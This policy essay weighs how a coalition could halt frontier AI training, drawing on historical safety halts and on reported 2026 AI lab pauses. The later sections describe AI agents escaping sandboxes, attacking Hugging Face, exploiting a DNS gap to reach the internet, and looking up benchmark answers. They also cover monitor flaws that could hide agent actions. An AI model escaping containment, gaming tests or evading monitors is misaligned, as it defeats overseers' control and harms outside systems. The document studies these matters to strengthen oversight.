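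The right did not survive long after the war. In November 1945 British and American officials drafted terms that would have replaced consent with consultation, but the two governments never finalized them. In August 1946 the US Atomic Energy Act cut off most technical cooperation. Congress had passed it without knowing about the Quebec Agreement, which the two leaders had kept secret. When leading senators learned in 1947 that a foreign government could veto the use of American bombs, they objected strongly. In January 1948 Britain gave up the right and let the United States take more of the available uranium, in return for limited technical information.

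The consent right lasted less than four and a half years. It rested on a secret promise between two leaders, and by the end of summer 1945 one had died and the other had lost office. A coalition's board would need a treaty and domestic laws anyway, and these would give its power to halt a firmer basis. They would not remove the consent right's other weakness, which was that the United States held the bombs and Britain could not physically stop their use.

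### Kill switches on another state's soil

MacAskill's kill switches are meant to supply the physical means to halt. They would guard against a founder breaking the agreement, for instance if the United States took full control of the data centres after creating AGI. The same equipment would also serve for safety halts, which would probably be more frequent.

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. Washington would find this more acceptable because the allies couldn't destroy American chips, but it would be much less effective as a halt. Suppose the United States owned half the chips and the other eight founders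 owned equal parts of the rest. If one ally destroyed its chips when a run had 100 days left, the others could finish in about 107 days. If all eight destroyed theirs, at enormous cost, the run would still finish in 200 days.

A state's physical control over equipment is most credible when the equipment is on its own soil. In January 1952, Truman and Churchill stated that using American bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision", four years after Britain had lost its broader right of consent. From the late 1950s until 1963, Britain also hosted American Thor missiles that needed two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American. British crews operated the missiles, so Britain's control did not depend on a promise alone.

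The draft treaty puts half of the project's computing power on the territory of founders other than the United States. Those governments could send their own police to shut down that half. In Texas or Virginia, American guards would control the building and American companies would control the power supply. Engineers there could disconnect a shutdown switch held by a foreign government before it was used. Allied staff at the site might notice, but they could not prevent it.

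In a sturdier design, the chips would work only while they received fresh digital permission from, say, six of the nine founders, rather than running until they received a signal to stop. If the permission lasted a week, a host that seized the data centre could use the chips for at most another week. Allied staff could carry the permissions into a building cut off from outside networks. But the chips would have to resist tampering by a government with physical possession of them and access to some of the world's best engineers.

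MacAskill proposes something similar for the finished model. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, so that decryption required two-thirds of the founders. One suitable method, Shamir's secret sharing, encodes the key in a curve and gives each founder a point on it. Any six founders could combine their points to recover the key, but five would learn nothing about it. This would not stop a run in progress, because the chips need usable weights to continue training. It could keep a stopped run from restarting if the saved copy was encrypted and the host had not secretly kept an unencrypted one.

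Even with perfect equipment, an ally can halt the model only if it is willing to. A prime minister who shut down American data centres because of a few log entries would risk her country's trade with the US and its military protection, and might be accused of helping China. She might do it if she believed the model was about to escape. If she thought the risk was 5%, she would more likely call Washington first. A switch she would not use without American approval adds little to the US vote.

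## What past state projects did when safety and speed conflicted

An official with the power to halt a project may choose not to. Officials on earlier state projects faced that choice under pressure from a war, a rival or a launch schedule, and some of those projects left good records of who wanted to stop and what happened next.

### The atomic bomb after the German threat faded

Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the early American and British work. Germany had decided against a large bomb effort in 1942, and by the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept that conclusion while any contrary reports remained unexplained. In November 1944 an American scientific intelligence team in Europe concluded from captured papers that Germany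 had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves was not fully satisfied until Germany's defeat the following spring.

His caution was understandable, given the possible consequences of a mistake. But in effect, it required anyone who wanted to slow the project to show that doing so was safe. Hardly any evidence could have met his standard while Germany was still fighting, because nobody can prove that a secret programme doesn't exist.

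Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left on Christmas Eve 1944. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that his reason for being there had disappeared once a German bomb was no longer a threat. Some colleagues stayed to find out whether their calculations were right, and others because they thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. A few agreed with him but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide how to use their work. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he added that some had thought of leaving once the test was over.

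Rotblat's departure had little chance of persuading anyone, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Rotblat published his own account four decades later, and historians have suggested that other factors also contributed to his leaving. Even so, the ban is relevant to a coalition, which would miss safety warnings if it let worried scientists resign but forbade them to explain why.

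The leaders who cited the war with Japan had a serious reason to continue, but it was different from the one that had brought many of the scientists to Los Alamos. A coalition formed to beat China might likewise discover that China was far behind and then find another reason to hurry.

### Could the first test ignite the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion released enough heat to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction could spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton.

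Burning air can keep burning only if fusion adds energy to it at least as fast as radiation carries energy away. The physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor, and anything above 1 meant that the reaction could not sustain itself. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, estimated that ignition was extremely unlikely. A fuller report written in 1946, a year after the test, used deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still put the lowest ratio at about 1.6. The ratio fell that low only at temperatures the bombs of the time could not reach.

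Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Compton and Oppenheimer had concluded in 1942 that further experiments were needed to rule out igniting the atmosphere. Scientists at Oak Ridge made those measurements only in the 1950s, after the United States had exploded many bombs. The results were reassuring, because nitrogen fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

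The participants disagreed about how much doubt remained. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe says the calculations showed that atmospheric ignition was impossible and settled the question. According to a 1959 magazine interview, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance had exceeded about three in a million. If that is accurate, he had a risk limit. Most AI developers have not published one, though Compton set his privately on behalf of everyone on Earth.

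In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously but criticises how they checked it. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to work. Ord cites the 1954 Castle Bravo test, which yielded about three times the expected 5 megatons because Los Alamos scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. The test shows that excellent physicists can overlook something large, but the comparison is a little harsh, because the Bravo figure was a best estimate, while the atmospheric ignition calculation used assumptions that overstated the danger at each step. Ord's remedies would have required few resources even in wartime. One team could have looked for the strongest arguments against proceeding, and another could have repeated the analysis independently.

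Compton later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Because of how the calculations turned out, he never had to make that choice, so we don't know whether the Manhattan Project would really have stopped.

### Ninety minutes of rain

Project leaders delayed the first test, code-named Trinity, by about an hour and a half because of a storm. Groves had ordered the test for 16 July 1945 because President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether he had the weapon. The scientists had planned to fire at 4:00 a.m., while people nearby were asleep. When the storm arrived, rain could have brought concentrated radioactive dust down on the surrounding area, but putting off the test would have sent Truman into the talks without an answer (Carr, 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*). The leaders fired at 5:29, after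 the forecaster had called the expected weather "possible but not ideal".

The planners of the Trinity nuclear test gave up some secrecy to make it safer, but they kept the date. They had 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles standing by to evacuate residents. Doctors had set a radiation level at which an evacuation would begin, but nobody was evacuated. A study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, completed in 2010, found that exposure rates in some public areas after the test were about 10,000 times higher than is now allowed. The safety plan had some effect on the hour of the test, but it protected nearby residents poorly.

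### Dissent that arrived too late

By the summer of 1945, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory were arguing about how to use the bomb. Although they weren't trying to stop a dangerous experiment, their dissent shows how far an objection could get inside the project. On 11 June a committee led by the physicist James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island first.

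The Interim Committee, which advised the President on atomic policy, recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb on Japan without warning, ten days before the Franck Report was written. The dissenters got a limited hearing when the committee asked a panel of four leading scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, whether a demonstration could work. The panel answered on 16 June that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and the committee reaffirmed its advice on 21 June.

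Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American programme, then organised a petition to Truman. Szilard and 69 others asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. The petition went through official channels, which led to Groves, the man responsible for delivering the bomb on time. Whatever his intentions, Groves had it by late July and did not pass it to the War Department's civilian leadership until 1 August, a week after the order to bomb had gone out. There is no sign that Truman saw it before the attack on Hiroshima five days later.

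### Challenger: the engineers who had to prove danger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was well below freezing. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the boosters, and the engineers feared that the cold would make them seal too slowly to contain the hot gas. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

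NASA managers challenged the evidence because one earlier flight had suffered O-ring damage at 75°F. Thiokol asked to confer in private, and there a senior executive told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then approved the launch without the engineers' agreement. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died.

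The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, found that Thiokol's management had reversed its recommendation against launching to accommodate a major customer. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, testified that the company normally had to show it was ready to fly, but that on the night before the launch "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which the company could not do.

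The data made a stronger case for delay than the argument that evening suggested, because the engineers had compared only the flights with damage. The commission looked at all the flights and found damage on three of the 20 at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. That should have been ample reason to wait for a warmer afternoon, even though it would not have proved that the next flight would fail.

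Thiokol also had something close to a veto, since one of the NASA managers who objected most strongly said that he would not launch against its advice. Thiokol gave up that veto because NASA, its customer, was displeased. A small coalition member might do the same if the host government questioned its judgement.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that managers at NASA and Thiokol had got used to O-ring damage over several years, rather than knowingly risking lives. Each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. This is more worrying than recklessness, because a more conscientious manager might not have noticed it. An AI developer could drift in the same way if each new model evaded its monitors a little more often and nothing terrible followed.

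### Apollo after the fire

NASA paused crewed flights during the race to the Moon after a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts on 27 January 1967, during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen at above normal air pressure, and the hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not get out. NASA did not fly astronauts again until 11 October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. In the meantime it redesigned the capsule with a quick-opening hatch, fewer flammable materials and a safer mixture of gases in the cabin on the pad.

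This delay is the best evidence here that a government in a declared race can accept a long pause. President Kennedy's deadline of a landing by the end of the decade still stood. But the delay set the program back less than it appears, because NASA continued uncrewed tests, including the first flight of its Moon rocket, and the lunar lander was late anyway. The Soviet Union, the rival in the race, also flew nobody for 18 months after a cosmonaut died on Soyuz 1 in April 1967.

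In September 1966 an executive at General Electric wrote to the manager of the Apollo spacecraft programme about the danger of fire in pure oxygen. The manager believed that NASA had enough margin to keep a fire from starting. NASA called a halt only after a fatal fire four months later.

NASA continued to take risks after the accident. In August 1968, when the lunar lander was behind schedule and American intelligence suspected that the Soviets might soon send people around the Moon, managers began planning to send Apollo 8 there in December. Its rocket had never carried a crew, and the rocket's previous test had gone badly. The mission succeeded, and NASA landed astronauts on the Moon the following July.

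### Columbia and independent technical authority

Seventeen years after Challenger, a piece of foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage from satellites or other military equipment, but managers did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke apart on its return on 1 February 2003, killing seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had again been asked to show that the situation was unsafe. NASA was working to meet a February 2004 date for a major part of the International Space Station. A later analysis concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible if managers had known about the damage early enough.

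The board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would set the technical requirements and alone could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal and check separately that a shuttle was ready to fly. The board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A programme manager could then choose between acceptable designs but couldn't declare a design acceptable because it was late.

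One of the board's models was SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy set up after the submarine Thresher sank in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy thinks a burst pipe joint probably started the flooding. Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect type exposed to sea pressure. During the submarine's last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the work did not delay the ship, and found 14% below standard. If the rest were similar, Thresher went to sea with about 400 substandard joints.

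SUBSAFE covers only the danger that a submarine floods and cannot resurface. For each relevant part, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning records of measurements or tests that someone else can verify. A missing record counts against the part. The programme manager controls the budget and schedule, the technical authority controls the requirements, and a separate safety office audits both. A submarine needs certification to operate without restrictions.

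The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when SUBSAFE began, and has lost one since. Many of the early losses involved primitive boats, so the years after the Second World War are a fairer baseline. The Navy lost three submarines in the about 18 years between the war and SUBSAFE, and at that rate it would have lost ten or eleven more by 2026. Better designs and training must explain part of the improvement, but the record is still impressive.

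The one exception was the submarine Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. The Navy had postponed Scorpion's full SUBSAFE work to shorten an overhaul and keep it available for duty. Nobody has established why it sank, so the missing work may not have been the cause. Even so, the Navy had bypassed its new rule within five years.

NASA's own safety oversight was weaker because objections from its senior safety officials weren't binding. Before a shuttle flight in July 2006, its chief engineer and chief safety officer both advised against launching because more foam might break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because waiting would put more pressure on later flights. The two men accepted his decision because the crew could have sheltered at the space station, and the shuttle landed safely. Their objection was on the record and reached the administrator,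 which was an improvement on 1986.

### When a halt held

| Case | Authority outside the schedule? | Who had to prove their case? | Harm people could see? | Could leaders afford delay? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb project, late 1944 | No | Those who would stop | No | They thought not | Work continued |
| Trinity storm, 1945 | No | Unclear | Rain and a known hazard | By hours | About 90 minutes' delay |
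| Challenger, 1986 | No | Those who would stop | Damaged seals, no deaths | Yes, but under pressure | Launch |
| Apollo, 1967 | Partly, through Congress | Those who would proceed | Three deaths | Yes | 20 months without crewed flights |
| Columbia in orbit, 2003 | No | Those who raised the alarm | No pictures of the damage | Yes, but under pressure | No pictures, no rescue |
| SUBSAFE, from 1963 | Yes | Those who would proceed | 129 deaths | Usually | A lasting rule, postponed for Scorpion |

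The long halt and the lasting rule both came after deaths, and regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after two fatal crashes. But governments can also stop before anyone is hurt. In June 2002 inspectors found small cracks in metal liners inside the shuttles' fuel lines, and NASA grounded the whole fleet until October, although nobody had been hurt. The same agency failed to act on the foam strike a few months later. One plausible difference is that an engineer could point to a crack, whereas the damage to Columbia's wing was still disputed.

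These few cases can show that a halt is possible in a race and how a warning gets lost, but not how often either happens. They are famous because of disasters, so they over-represent warnings that proved right. Most objections before flights that landed safely have been forgotten, along with any quiet delay that prevented an accident. The conditions that favour safety also tend to occur together. After a fatal accident, the burden of proof shifts, outsiders gain authority and leaders find that they can wait, so these cases can't show which condition allowed safety to take priority. Ord warns against relying too heavily on the bomb project alone, and adding several American engineering programmes only partly solves that problem.

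### Where AI differs

Apollo engineers could take the burnt capsule apart, and after Thresher the Navy could test pipe joints, but an AI developer might not get a small accident to learn from. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that losing control of a system more powerful than people would be irreversible, so a project may be unable to solve the problem by trial and error. She suggests tracking measurable warning signs instead, such as whether deception becomes easier or harder to remove as models grow. The project would have to act on these signs as NASA acted on deaths, even though deception rates are much easier to dispute than a wrecked capsule.

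Evidence about alignment also differs in kind from the evidence these projects used, so a coalition couldn't simply copy SUBSAFE's demand for objective evidence. Bethe could compare two physical rates, but no comparable theory exists for the aims of an AI model. Unlike an O-ring, a model may also recognise a test and behave better because of it.

A coalition project could demand the same kind of evidence for containment that SUBSAFE demands for submarines. An inspector can use records and repeat tests to check whether a data centre has an unapproved outside connection, whether the monitors cover every user and whether staff can shut down every copy of a model. SUBSAFE began with a similarly limited aim, which was to keep water out of the submarine. Certification gives the Navy good evidence that a submarine can do that, but a certified submarine can still catch fire or collide with a ship.

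## What AI developers and governments did about pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some frontier training in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI did so again in September. In most cases a model had got out of the environment where it was supposed to be working, and nobody had died in any of them. The companies decided for themselves what to stop, for how long, and what repairs would be enough to start again.

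### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

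Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace and the world is no safer. The racing models give this argument some support when rivals are close behind. But a close race is also when a promise to pause would matter most, and Anthropic would judge its own lead, which nobody can yet measure well. A defender could reply that a promise the company would have broken under pressure was worth little. Anthropic did halt some work that summer without the old pledge, which slightly supports this defence.

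### After the Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Newer models are also more persistent. OpenAI has described one that often kept looking for ways out of its sandbox (the sealed environment it ran in) when earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user.

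OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and let some of it resume under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

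The second reason for these measures was Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August OpenAI said Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking, and slowed the model's development and release. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks.

Under its new monitoring rules, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could still run for an hour after the activity is detected, while the theft of weights in the earlier example took 27 minutes. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts as they happen, ends the task and alerts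 a human.

Monitoring takes extra computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. A competitor that skips monitoring can use that computing power for something else.

The cost of the pause itself is harder to estimate. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a figure that excludes the cost of the delays. Astra's training used more than 100,000 chips, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). Leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. OpenAI could use much of its hardware for other work, though, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety.

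OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the largest run had restarted on 28 August, after the new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. This was a good reason to trust Astra more than Sol, but weaker support for the restarted run. That run was meant to produce later versions of Astra, and alignment can get worse from one version to the next. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI later withheld, was more deceptive in tests than Astra.

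### Anthropic's partial pause

On 14 August Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Four days later OpenAI announced that it had paused. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip" and noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic had also halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It did so because its models, running without their normal cyber safeguards for a test, had acted against real systems in a series of incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of the work had already resumed under new safeguards,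 so the public learned of the halt mainly after it was over. The article also reported that neither company was stopping.

### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it wrote code to query other search engines, but these attempts failed at first. It guessed that the question came from a public test called BrowseComp, downloaded the test from the stored web pages and looked through the questions for an answer. It also found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used that gap to reach a public chatbot on the live internet.

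OpenAI stopped the run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's explanation that the safety case had assumed the model "could not access the live internet". The safety case worked as it should, because it named an assumption that staff could check, and the run ended once that assumption proved false. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

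It also decided never to resume training the model involved, which went further than repairing the network required. The scoring system had correctly penalised what the agent did, so the fault was not simply a badly designed reward.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate that the isolation should have prevented. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and resumed on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

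OpenAI counts the pause as 11 days, which puts its start on 20 September. It stopped the first run before deciding on the wider halt, which it had announced by 25 September, so most of the affected work may have stopped for as little as six days. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

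The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

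During the September pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI made that decision separately from the pause, because of how the model behaved in tests.

| Start (2026) | Who decided | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US Commerce Department for foreigners; Anthropic for everyone else | A reported way around safeguards | Use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The order left training by American staff possible | 30 June |
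| July | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack | Research runs able to execute code or reach the internet | Work on customer products | In stages; many still paused on 18 August |
| July or August | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and other research | After two weeks |
| July or August | OpenAI | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | 28 August |
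| 7 August | OpenAI | Early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Parts of Astra's development and release | Work that met stricter security rules | Release on 3 September |
| Summer | Anthropic | Its models' actions against real systems | Outside hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Other development | Mostly over by 1 September |
| 20 September | OpenAI | An agent reached the internet | One run, then all training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Less capable models were outside the pause | 1 October, except for the abandoned model |
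| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | Poor results in alignment tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Astra stayed available | October release cancelled |

Two of these decisions, on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, followed tests rather than an accident. They are the best evidence that a developer in a race will sometimes act on a warning alone. But both mainly affected a release, and Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI's first warning.

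The pauses were also short compared with the lead American companies seem to have. UK AISI found that recent Chinese models matched the hacking ability of American ones released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted at most 25 days in total, about a fifth of a four-month lead. They don't show what the company would do if a repair took half a year or a rival were only two weeks behind.

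### The pressure to continue

Competitors kept releasing models while OpenAI was paused. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's agent reached the internet. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed, though only a restricted group got access at first. Neither company had a duty to wait, and the gap was in OpenAI's network, but OpenAI's managers could see what they might lose with each week of delay.

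The US government did little to encourage developers to slow down. President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. On September 29 he promised never to "stifle" AI and signed the White House Accord, whose controls are voluntary.

According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on 15 September that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A general slowdown might be unnecessary if every developer stopped when its own model was unsafe, but each would have to recognise the danger and be willing to lose ground while others advanced. Anthropic had declined to promise the latter in February.

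### Calls to slow down together

By August a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" was circulating among employees of the leading AI companies. Axios described the companies as having joined forces behind it, and called "pacing" a blander word than "stopping". In early September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10%.

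Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on 12 September with the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed support. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step of the three that a company can take alone.

In Gan's model, the second step, a common limit on research, would reduce the risk most because it removes each company's reason to hurry. It is also the hardest step for companies to arrange, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law. They would probably need a government to approve or impose the agreement, and none had publicly done so by early December.

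Governments responded with a joint statement, launched by 22 leaders on 21 September and published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders asked companies for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

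The Call does not explicitly propose a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. It is not binding and specifies no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Even if the institution had existed when OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the Call's wording would have given it only the power to hold a meeting. Four of the nine founders in MacAskill's proposed joint project were on the launch list: Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. The other five were not, including the United States, where the paused models were being trained.

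Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* against starting with a global agreement, because negotiations would take years while the companies carried on. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce hacking laws and existing EU law, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Enforcement would be faster than a treaty. But hacking laws often require intent, which is hard to prove when nobody told the agents to attack, and the EU AI Act does not cover most development before a model reaches the market.

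The text of November's Paris Declaration published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the Call among its foundations. Its shutdown promise left developers to decide when to stop. The United States and China agreed to keep talking about AI safety, but neither announced a limit on training.

### Who could have made a halt last longer

No allied government or AI institute is publicly known to have ordered or prolonged any of these training pauses. The closest case is the June order on Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days but targeted foreign users rather than training. In August, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its own plan to delay Astra.

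Allied institutes supplied evidence, but developers could continue despite the findings. UK AISI tested Astra before its release and reported separately that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests.

A coalition could have helped most with the decision to restart. Stopping in September was an easy decision because OpenAI knew that its network had a hole. It was harder to judge whether the repairs were good enough by 1 October, and OpenAI made that judgment alone. If the coalition had required an outside team to repeat the escape tests, and the team had needed three weeks, training would have resumed on 22 October, after a 32-day pause. A pause of that length matters, but it would have used only about a quarter of a four-month lead.

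Member states could also have asked other developers to look for similar weaknesses. The weakness that the agent used in September was a configuration error in OpenAI's own network, but the escape tests that followed revealed a separate flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Other developers that used Brotli could have had the same problem. A compulsory check at every company would be more practical than a compulsory halt. If five developers each had three incidents a year, and all five stopped for two weeks after every incident, they would be idle for 30 weeks of the year.

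An outside veto on restarting could make companies less willing to pause. In 2026 a developer that paused knew it could resume when it was satisfied. If pausing meant letting nine governments decide when to resume, its managers might describe the next pause as maintenance, or repair the fault while the model kept running. The coalition would therefore have to begin its review whenever a listed type of incident occurred, whether or not the company had paused.
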